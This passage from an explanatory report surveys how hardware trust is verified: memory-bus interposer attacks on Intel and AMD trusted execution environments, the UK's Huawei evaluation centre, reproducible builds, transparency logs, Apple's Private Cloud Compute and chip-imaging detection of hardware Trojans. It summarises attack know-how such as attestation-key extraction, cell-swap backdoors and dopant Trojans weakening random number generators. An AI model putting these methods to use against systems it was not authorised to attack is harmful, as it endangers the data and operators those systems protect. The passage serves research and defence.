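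Battering RAM followed in September 2025 and used a $50 interposer to defeat enforcement on both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX. Its makers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say the device behaves normally during start-up and passes all the trust checks before it begins the attack. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) notes that it therefore also defeated the firmware defences that followed BadRAM. The attack works on servers with the older DDR4 memory and requires access to the motherboard. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the team is based, suggests that maintenance staff or a government agency could get that access without leaving a trace.

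WireTap, made public the same day, broke attestation's guarantee that the hardware is genuine. The researchers extracted an SGX signing key from a DDR4 server in under 45 minutes, using less than $1,000 of equipment. These figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Intel acknowledged that attackers could use either WireTap or Battering RAM against SGX attestation keys, but ruled both attacks out of scope.

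TEE.fail, the attack by Chuang and colleagues, extended this to DDR5 memory and to TDX. It cost about the same, and the Ritual engineer estimates that it takes about 15 minutes. The team forged a TDX report that passed as UpToDate despite its nonsensical measurements. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key of a program inside a protected virtual machine, so enforcement failed there too. Intel responded by restating that such attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

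The underlying weakness is that when the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical, so an observer can compare the two. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption at every write and resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up that defence when it raised the limit to 1 TB for servers. Intel could repair the migration flaw CVE-2025-30513 with new software, but it has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption. Existing processors will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

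### Attacks that need only software

Some flaws found by outsiders can be exploited without a physical attack, so Intel and AMD cannot dismiss them on that ground. In February 2025, according to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function when checking the signature on new microcode. An attacker who controlled the host's software could load microcode that AMD had never approved, without special equipment. This was a failure of enforcement, and arguably of coverage too, because the attestation report gives the microcode's version number but no fingerprint of its contents. AMD released updates with higher security version numbers, so relying parties can refuse machines that lack the updates.

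AMD responded the same way to two attacks from 2026 that also broke enforcement using only software. StackWarp could corrupt data inside a protected virtual machine or divert the program running there, and Fabricked interfered with the processor's internal routing during start-up.

A third result from 2026 is more serious for attestation. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. Other researchers had obtained this secret by disturbing the chip's power supply, but Shen and Qin needed only control of the host and the ability to replace its start-up firmware, which an operator can do through the server's management controller. SEV-SNP's threat model includes a malicious operator with both powers.

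AMD designed its versioned keys so that an attacker who took over old firmware could not sign as newer firmware. But someone with the root secret can derive the key for any version, so a valid signature no longer proves that a report is genuine, and the version numbers in the report cannot be trusted either. The check that Meta added to WhatsApp, which compares the version in the report with the version in the certificate, would not detect such a forgery.

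AMD replied that no action was necessary. Its internal expert reasoned that the attacker must first exploit another flaw, which itself builds on a vulnerability that AMD disclosed in 2021. This reasoning is unconvincing because AMD introduced versioned keys to contain attackers who have already exploited old firmware. The 2021 vulnerability is also in read-only code, which AMD can't replace in chips it has already sold. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their result does not show that later generations share the weakness.

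### Why one extracted key matters to everyone

A failure of enforcement puts the data on that machine at risk, but an extracted signing key can also harm people who have never used the machine it came from. For example, a company's key server might release the decryption key for a secret model to any TDX machine that is up to date and runs the approved program. An attacker could buy one of these machines, extract its signing key and sign a report containing the approved measurements. The key server would find a valid certificate, a fresh nonce and the right measurements, and would send the decryption key to what may be an ordinary computer.

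A key stolen from one TDX server could defeat the check even if every other TDX server worked perfectly and the company's own rented machines were in a well-guarded building, because the key server accepts any chip that Intel has certified. Proof that a chip is genuine is therefore only as strong as the protection on the least protected chip the relying party accepts. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it knows which one to revoke, but a careful thief would not reveal the theft.

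Chuang and colleagues suggest that relying parties accept only particular processors known to be in secure places, or require proof of a machine's location. Several blockchain projects have begun to do this. Intel has also published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor. Such a statement would be useful because Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run it on a server at home and get a TDX report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud. Intel had not released the tools for the scheme when the engineer wrote. A relying party who uses the scheme also has to trust the operator's signature.

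### When "out of scope" is a fair answer

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for excluding interposers. AMD stated the exclusion in its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP, long before these attacks, so a customer who read it got what AMD had promised. Both companies designed their server products for data centres, where the operator controls who can reach the machines. The Ritual engineer, who is otherwise critical, describes armed guards and biometric checks at Google's sites and concedes that relying on such protection is sensible against most attackers.

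Many users, however, choose TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a certified machine join, wherever it is, and treat the attestation report as sufficient proof. The exclusion removes the protection these networks were counting on. The WireTap paper advises them to stop admitting unknown machines as trusted members. A customer that keeps its machines in a guarded data centre is still exposed if its verifier accepts chips from elsewhere.

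This reflects a disagreement about what the technology is for. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze rejects the aim of removing the host from what a user must trust, and thinks the real purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. On that view, excluding physical attacks from the threat model matters little. But vendors and cloud companies also advertise protection from the operator, and a buyer who believes them will read an attestation report as a stronger guarantee than the threat model supports. A vendor could reduce the confusion by stating that physical attacks are excluded wherever it promises this protection.

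### What a failed attack would prove

A successful attack on a purchased device is unusually strong evidence because it works on the product as sold, and others can repeat it without the vendor's cooperation.

The absence of a successful attack is much weaker evidence. AMD briefly acknowledged the flaw behind the Milan attack in 2021, but more than four years passed before anyone showed publicly that it was exploitable. Earlier research had put the cost of a memory-bus attack at about $170,000, and operators of TEE-based services argued that such attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. Chuang and colleagues then built their setup from second-hand parts. A relying party who took the lack of published attacks during those years as proof of security would have been wrong, and no test available to outsiders would have revealed the mistake until someone carried out a successful attack.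 The same caution applies to the CUDA path in NVIDIA's GPU, where an outside observer would have seen the same encrypted traffic whether or not the closed software contained a flaw.

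## A standing evaluation centre: the United Kingdom's inspection of Huawei equipment

In 2010 the British government and Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed to set up a permanent laboratory to look for security flaws in the products Huawei sold to British phone and broadband companies. Huawei had become more important in Britain since 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and the government saw a possible risk to national security. The laboratory, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), examined telecoms equipment rather than TEEs, but it is relevant to attestation because it is the best-documented long attempt to verify the products of a vendor that the customer distrusts. Its staff also had source code, hardware and years of time, which outside testers usually lack.

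### How the centre worked

Huawei owned the centre, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and paid all its costs. The staff worked for Huawei but needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance arrived, which typically took six months. In 2017 the centre removed three recruits who were refused clearance. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ directed the technical work at first, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did so later.

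In 2013 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about the centre and asked for an urgent review of its effectiveness. According to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the government concluded that GCHQ should direct the appointment of the centre's senior staff. The government also created an oversight board, which began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mainly from government departments and telecoms companies. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision when members disagreed.

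The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. Despite the pandemic, they produced 30 reports that year. Of these, 24 covered single products, five covered products as a telecoms company had combined them in its network, and one covered software quality. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

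The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* records, however, that in 2019 the centre found a vulnerability serious enough to delay giving Huawei the full details until the British side had assessed the danger. In the reviews of Intel's TDX, by contrast, Intel received all the findings first and set the date for telling customers.

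### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Annual Report 2018* could offer "only limited assurance", and the 2019 and 2020 reports kept that wording. The conclusions of the 2021 report do not repeat the phrase, but they state that the quality of Huawei's software had not improved overall during 2020.

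In 2018 the board gave two main reasons for changing its verdict, neither of which was the discovery of a backdoor. First, the centre could not show that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. Second, Huawei had built many products around another company's old operating system, whose mainstream support would end in 2020, before the products went out of use. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the telecoms companies had updated or replaced 52% of the affected circuit boards. Another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining quarter were still in use.

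A third reason, the quality of the code, became prominent in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The centre had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. In places, the source code called a safe memory-copying function, but a definition elsewhere made the compiler substitute an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

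Huawei accepted the criticism. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, it called the findings vital input to a company-wide overhaul with an initial budget of $2 billion. A year later the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan for spending the money.

An audit of Huawei's development process reached much more favourable conclusions. Araby, Persson and colleagues (2020), in *Huawei RAN NESAS Audit Report Summary Report Mar 2020*, assessed the process over five days for a scheme run by the mobile industry's trade association. They rated it compliant with requirements including version control, source-code review and security testing, for product lines that included the same 4G base station. The centre examined that base station's software in 2018 and 2019, and both times found developers breaking Huawei's own coding rules. The versions may have differed, but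 a relying party who had only the process audit would have had no warning of these problems.

The NCSC regarded the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. This is a reasonable view of the centre's ability to find faults, and telecoms companies can take precautions against faults they know about. The centre was less successful at getting Huawei to remove the causes. The NCSC's predecessor had demanded proper control of source code and build tools in 2010. The centre reported in 2016 that many problems remained, but Huawei rejected the report, and the centre found the same problems again in 2018.

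The NCSC also stated that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. An attacker could exploit a flaw whether it was deliberate or accidental, and code review alone can seldom establish which it is, because anyone who planted a flaw would try to make it look like a mistake. The centre was reporting several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues a year, so a deliberate one would have been hard to pick out.

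### Tying the source code to the program

A source-code review reveals little about a device if the vendor can install a program built from different code. To establish binary equivalence, reviewers compile the source code they reviewed into a program and compare it with the vendor's release.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and could not do it, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. The team in China had extracted only what it considered necessary for the features British companies had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, three months ahead of schedule. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The centre was therefore still reviewing incomplete source code at the time of the favourable verdict in 2015.

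Having the complete source code did not solve the problem, because two builds from the same source can differ for innocent reasons. A compiler may write the date into the program, or arrange its parts in whatever order they finish compiling. Some of Huawei's tools could give different results from the same input, and others optimised the code according to the settings of the computer they ran on. Its build virtual machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. A reviewer has to explain every difference, even if there are thousands, because any one might be a deliberate change. The NCSC therefore did not require identical programs, but it expected Huawei's source code to be easy to link to the installed product and any differences to be easy to explain.

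| Year | Progress towards binary equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails |
| 2016 | Huawei promises complete source code and build tools |
| 2017 | One of four pilot products, used in broadband networks, builds repeatably |
| 2018 | No British company can install that version, because it needs other versions they do not have; checks on the other three pilots are unfinished |
| 2019 | The centre verifies eight product builds |
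| 2020 | Huawei again meets the NCSC's standard for eight product builds, and promises to do so for all official releases sold in Britain from December |

Getting from the first attempt to eight verified builds took eight years, with a government pressing the vendor throughout. Even then, the board described binary equivalence in 2020 as "a bespoke project" and not a normal result of how Huawei built software, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Each result also applied to only one build. In 2019 four British companies were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse all five. Huawei told the NCSC that the versions belonged to a global product line but gave no evidence, so the centre could not use reviews done in other countries.

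The board pointed out in 2019 that proving binary equivalence between the source code and the program "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". It does mean that the findings of a source-code review, good or bad, are evidence about the product.

### Evidence on the centre's own independence

Every year the board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to check whether the centre could work without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters. Auditors with security clearance examined its budget, staffing, purchasing, planning and reporting, and the cooperation it received from the rest of Huawei. They did not assess the staff's technical ability, the quality of the tests, or access to the building and computers. They also gave no opinion on whether the arrangement was suitable for supervising Huawei.

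The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence and repeatedly called it world-class. But the NCSC also directed the centre's work, and the NCSC's chief executive chaired the board. The arrangement provided an outside check on the centre's management, but not on whether its tests were thorough.

The audits found mostly small lapses. In 2019, Huawei received three of the centre's reports before the government or the telecoms companies did. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its software so that this could not happen again. Huawei's letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff expired at the end of 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it.

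The supply of equipment was a more persistent problem. The centre had to request the hardware it tested from Huawei, which was supposed to deliver it within an agreed time. Five of 30 hardware deliveries were late in 2019, and six of nine in 2020. The board accepted the delays because they had not disrupted the centre's work. But for an auditor who suspects the vendor of altering hardware, the larger problem is that the vendor knows which product the auditor wants and has weeks to choose or prepare the unit. Taking equipment from a telecoms company's own stock would remove that opportunity.

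The board was much firmer about who should choose the products. During 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice in practice, and the board responded that the NCSC must be able to decide "freely, in its sole discretion" what the centre examined, and that no contract or negotiation should restrict it. A vendor that can influence the selection can keep its worst product out of the audit without interfering in any test.

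Outsiders could not check the centre's selection of equipment. In a 2019 answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government declined to list what the centre had and had not evaluated, because the information was commercially sensitive.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Huawei's ownership of the centre did not soften the findings. The board, which included Huawei representatives, adopted its most critical reports unanimously. The centre's independence depended on safeguards that most vendor-funded audits lack: the government chose the work, customers received the results directly, and the board published an assessment every year.

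### What became of the centre

In July 2020 the government announced that telecoms companies would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was a change in American sanctions that restricted the components Huawei could use. The centre's ten years of knowledge about Huawei's existing equipment was of limited help once those components changed. It had already begun to examine redesigned products and expected to need much more work on hardware to reach the same level of confidence. The NCSC concluded that it and the centre might be unable to give enough assurance about some future products.

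The sanctions also covered Huawei's British subsidiary and made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools, so in November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited.

The 2021 report was the last the board is known to have published. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a newspaper report that Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, decided to withhold the next one, although work in Banbury continued. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the department responsible for telecoms later said the board's examination of Huawei's equipment had ended and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it.

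It is less clear whether the centre itself still operates. *For Britain, China remains a ‘threat’* (Edwards, 2026) describes it in the past tense but does not report that it closed. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company that holds the centre as still active after a filing in December 2023. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a commercial copy of the register, lists another filing in December 2025. A company can make such filings without testing anything, so they do not establish that evaluations continue. Huawei equipment did remain in British networks in October 2024, when a minister, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024), gave the remaining deadlines for removing it as the ends of 2025 and 2027.

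British policy has since moved further towards excluding suppliers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal to extend the powers first used against Huawei to energy, transport, health and data centres. Ministers could order a company to stop using a supplier without publicly naming that supplier.

### Reproducible builds

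Software developers now use a stricter form of binary equivalence, called a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a program that is identical to the last bit. Developers fix the version of every tool and library, and remove anything that varies between builds, such as dates, folder names and the order of files. People who do not trust one another can then build the program separately and compare fingerprints.

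Attestation needs this exactness because a program that is equivalent but not identical to the vendor's has a different measurement. With a reproducible build, a relying party can calculate the reference value from the source code instead of accepting the vendor's figure. However, vendors sign their firmware, and outsiders do not have the signing key, so they have to leave the signature out of the comparison.

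Matching builds can still share a hidden fault. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, while their source code looked innocent. Everyone who used that compiler would get the same compromised program with the same fingerprint. Repeating the build with an unrelated compiler makes such an attack much harder to hide. Outsiders also can't use reproducible builds when the vendor keeps the source code private, as NVIDIA does with its GPU firmware. WhatsApp's auditors found that outsiders could not rebuild its server images either.

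### Public transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without leaving evidence. The log takes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single number, the root, represents the entire list. The operator signs the root. To prove that an entry is on the list, the operator supplies the other fingerprints needed to calculate the root from that entry. A list of *n* entries requires about log₂ *n* fingerprints, so a million entries require only 20. A similar proof shows that today's list contains yesterday's list unchanged.

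If an app accepts only servers whose measurements are in the log, as WhatsApp's does, a vendor cannot direct one customer to an altered program without publishing that program's fingerprint. The log therefore provides some evidence that customers get the same software, but none that they get the same hardware. Such a log might have helped the NCSC, which could not tell whether reviewers abroad were looking at the same Huawei programs as the centre.

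A dishonest log operator could show the victim one list and everybody else another. Both lists would pass the proofs, so independent observers have to compare the roots that different users receive. Even an honestly run log records an attack but does not stop it, and the record is useful only if somebody checks it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers use Apple's own chips. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestation reports and encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in Apple's public log can read it.

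Apple also promised to publish the software image for every version in service within 90 days of adding it to the log. An image contains all the programs the server runs, and Apple promised to include the start-up code and the security processor's firmware unencrypted. In October 2024 it released tools for running these images in a virtual machine on a Mac, along with the source code of some security-critical components. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious vulnerabilities.

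Publishing the image lets researchers examine the program that the servers run. This largely avoids the problem that occupied the Huawei centre for years, which was proving that a program matches its source code. However, compiled programs are much harder to understand than source code, so a well-hidden flaw is easier to miss. The 90-day limit also means that people may use a version for up to three months before outsiders can read it.

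Apple's customers still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, certifies their keys, operates the log and writes the software that a user's device runs to check the servers. If Apple gave one person's phone an update that skipped the check, the log would contain no record of it. Researchers can't use the virtual machine to check the hardware, because it runs the published software on their own Macs, without the server's circuits.

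Apple says it checks for altered servers by taking high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and inspecting the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. This addresses uniformity more directly than anything in the Huawei arrangement. But Apple chose the observer, and it does not offer the images to outsiders in its description of the procedure. To check the result, outsiders would need either those images or a server of their own to open.

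## Physical inspection of the chip

An outsider who obtained a server could also open its processor and examine the circuits. Reviewers who read the hardware design code have not seen the chip the factory made from it. Physical inspection compares the chip with its design, so it can reveal a hardware Trojan that leaves the attestation report unchanged.

Most companies that design chips own no factory, so they send a layout file, which records the shape and position of every part, to a foundry that manufactures the chip. IHP's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) summarises a study for Germany's BSI that found an attacker could harm a chip's security or function at every step of this process. No software update can remove a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip itself, once the chip is finished. However, there is little evidence that anyone has used one. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level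 Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted that all the examples known at the time came from academic research.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Designers build digital circuits from the foundry's library of standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps between them. Someone with access to the layout file, perhaps a single foundry employee, could replace a filler cell with a working one or swap one working cell for another.

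The cells are in the lowest layer of the chip, beneath the wiring, so the laboratory images them from the back. Technicians mill away most of the silicon, dissolve the rest with a chemical, and take thousands of overlapping images with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins the images, lines them up with the layout file, and cuts out a picture of each cell. The vias, tiny vertical connections to the wiring, appear as bright spots.

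Where the layout shows a filler cell, the software checks for vias, which a filler should not have. It compares each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of the same cell type and flags any that differ. The reference pictures come from the chip under inspection, so the laboratory does not need a second chip known to be clean.

### The 2023 study

*Unlocking Hardware Security*, by Walendy, e7p and Becker, says that industry knows such techniques well but that thorough public case studies were missing. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, supplied one in 2023. Moos had designed four chips during doctoral research, so the researchers had both the chips and their layouts.

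Nobody could plant a Trojan in a finished chip, so Moos, acting as the red team, altered the layout files instead. The chips therefore differed from their files, as they would if a foundry had tampered with them. According to *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, each file contained ten changes. In four places, the file showed a filler cell where the chip had a working cell, which imitated an added cell. In the other six, it showed a different working cell of the same size. The red team chose the positions at random, and the blue team had to find the changes.

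| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Exchanged cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

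The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells. The table's total of 3,410,580 cells is larger, apparently because it includes filler cells. A person could check 517 pictures in a day or two, so the false alarms added little work at this scale.

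All three misses were exchanged cells on the 28 nm chip. The images of that chip were noisier, and a speck of dust or hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software to improve the result. They also suspected that the 28 nm library contained more cells that look alike, but six exchanges per chip were too few to separate this effect from that of the noisier images.

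### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to settle this. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove the noise, then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the share of vias that match. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

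The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older technologies and 0.5 for 28 nm. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Better microscopes would therefore solve only part of the problem. Most of the lookalike pairs are logical opposites, meaning one cell outputs 1 exactly when the other outputs 0.

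With this method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three the blue team had missed. They had fewer false alarms on the 28 nm chip but more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias.

This perfect score is weak evidence that inspection would catch a skilled attacker, who would choose lookalike cells instead of exchanging cells at random. To show the danger, the researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. Exchanging two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. They never manufactured the altered chip, but the existing images show how closely each new cell would resemble the one it replaced. Ordinary use would soon expose this backdoor because it is always active. A backdoor activated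 only by a rare trigger would need many more exchanges, which would give an inspector more chances to find it.

Designers can prevent the problem with little increase in chip area or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs from their 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Designers have to bar the cells before manufacture, so this method cannot help with processors already on sale.

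### What the comparison cannot settle

For a commercial processor, the laboratory has to get the true layout file from the vendor. Both research teams assumed that the design was honest when it left the designer. If the vendor included a backdoor, or bought a circuit block that contained one, the backdoor would be in both the chip and the layout, and the comparison would find no difference. The method therefore protects a vendor from its foundry much better than it protects a customer from the vendor.

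The comparison is the hardware counterpart of binary equivalence, so someone still has to review the design and confirm that the layout implements it. Open designs help only with the review. For example, Caliptra's circuit design is public, but each chip maker produces its own layout from it.

Images of the lowest layer don't show the wiring above it, so an auditor might not notice if the foundry only rerouted a wire. A laboratory can strip and image the wiring layers from the front, but this is harder and more expensive.

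Finally, the inspection destroys the chip, so a chip that passes can't be used, and the result applies to other chips only if they are the same. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could pay for a second set of masks, the stencils that print the circuits, and put the Trojan in only part of a batch. In that case, the number of chips the laboratory opens matters as much as how well it examines each one.

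### Changes to the doping

An attacker can alter a transistor without changing its shape. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon to control how it conducts. Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker who changes the dopants in a few places can make an inverter output 1 all the time instead of reversing its input. The metal, the transistor outlines and the other features that inspectors usually compare stay the same.

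"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" (2013) showed how to weaken the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors by changing the doping of existing transistors, without altering the wiring. The generator encrypts one random 128-bit value using another as the key. The Trojan fixed the whole key and 96 bits of the other value, leaving 32 random bits. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests, and the altered generator could pass the chip's built-in self-test. An attacker who knew the fixed bits would have to try only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities, which is easy for an ordinary computer. A signing key made with such a generator would be just as easy to find.

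A year later, Sugawara and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal these changes after all. The beam charges the chip's surface, and the dopants affect how quickly fresh electrons neutralize that charge. Areas where this happens faster look brighter. On a 180 nm test chip, the team distinguished all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

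To detect doping changes, researchers had to polish the chip down to the contact layer just above the transistors and use up to four times the magnification needed for a wiring layer, which takes up to 16 times as many images. They estimated that a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 images at the lower magnification, so it could need more than 1,200 at the higher one. Dorschel and colleagues consider it costly and difficult to get such images at consistent quality across a whole chip, and they left doping changes out of their study. An inspection report should therefore state whether the laboratory looked for doping changes.

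### Infrared light and X-rays

Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,100 nm. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used light close to this limit and an ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter to photograph circuits through the back of a chip. The chip can stay in the finished product if its package leaves the back exposed. A user could therefore inspect the same chip that will handle the data, which no destructive method allows.

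The images resolve details of about one micrometre (1,000 nm). A logic gate at 28 nm is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so an inspector can count memory blocks and measure their size but cannot identify single gates. Huang proposes to combine the images with a self-test that designers would have to build into the chip. The test would be so complex that a Trojan would need a visibly large circuit to fake the answers. According to *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024), by April 2024 Huang had a machine that photographed a whole chip in a few hundred tiles, but had not yet written the software to estimate the number of gates in each region.

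X-rays reveal much finer detail, in three dimensions. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images of a modern chip at 4 nm resolution, made with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The researchers cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, so they too destroyed the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours and that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce this to one. The institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution with a method that does not require an isolated sample.

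Few laboratories have a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes work at NIST that instead produced X-rays inside a modified electron microscope. The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. They calculated that two hours would have given similar quality. They first had to thin the chip until only a few micrometres of circuitry on a thin layer of silicon remained.

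| Method | Finest detail | Area covered | Time | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back (Puschner and colleagues) | Single cells at 28 nm | About 1–2 mm² | 23–53 hours | Destroyed |
| Infrared (Huang) | About 1,000 nm | Whole chip | A few hundred images | Unharmed |
| Laboratory X-ray (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75–80 nm | About 0.0004 mm² | Just over 10 hours | Thinned |
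| Synchrotron X-ray (Paul Scherrer Institute) | 4 nm | Less than 0.00002 mm² | 40 hours | Sample cut out |

Newer synchrotron instruments can map larger areas. Rose's *The PtychoProbe Beamline* describes one at Argonne National Laboratory that can map a flat area of 10 by 10 mm and is due to open to users in mid-2026. But even X-rays that pass through an intact chip may damage it. The US Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* names radiation damage as a particular concern for microchips.

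### The scale of an AI processor

A large AI processor has about 80 billion transistors. The Paul Scherrer Institute gives a density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre for advanced chips, which puts the processor's area at about 800 mm². That is roughly 134 times the combined area of the four chips in the 2023 study, which was 5.95 mm².

Its cells are also much smaller, so a fairer comparison counts cells. If an average cell has four transistors, the processor has 20 billion cells, nearly 6,000 times as many as the four chips combined. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need

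20 billion ÷ 1.47 million × 36 hours ≈ 490,000 hours,

or about 56 years. The same rate of false alarms would produce some 4.9 million pictures to check. Somebody who judged one every ten seconds would need nearly seven working years. These figures are rough, because much of a processor is memory with a regular pattern that is easier to check, and a commercial laboratory could run many faster microscopes side by side. NIST's X-ray method would take about 2,500 years at its demonstrated speed, and its images would be too coarse to show the transistors.

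The calculation also assumes that the method still works on much smaller cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as cells shrink, although they had only one library at 28 nm and none below it. Published work on newer technologies is mostly about inserting Trojans or keeping them out. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers, and even highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest took place entirely before manufacture, so it does not show whether an inspector could find such Trojans in a real chip.

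A sensible first step would be to image only the root of trust, meaning the blocks that store keys, take measurements and sign attestation reports, which would save an auditor most of the work. But this would miss a circuit that copies customers' data elsewhere on the chip, and such a circuit could be in any block the data pass through, including the memory controller and the links to other chips.

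## How many devices to examine, and what a clean sample shows

Finding one chip sound after taking it apart does not prove that the next chip off the production line is sound. To support a claim that the devices are all alike, an auditor has to test a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with this problem in checking that states are not diverting civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons. It cannot measure every container in a fuel plant, so it measures a random sample large enough that it would probably detect a diversion.

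### The size of the sample

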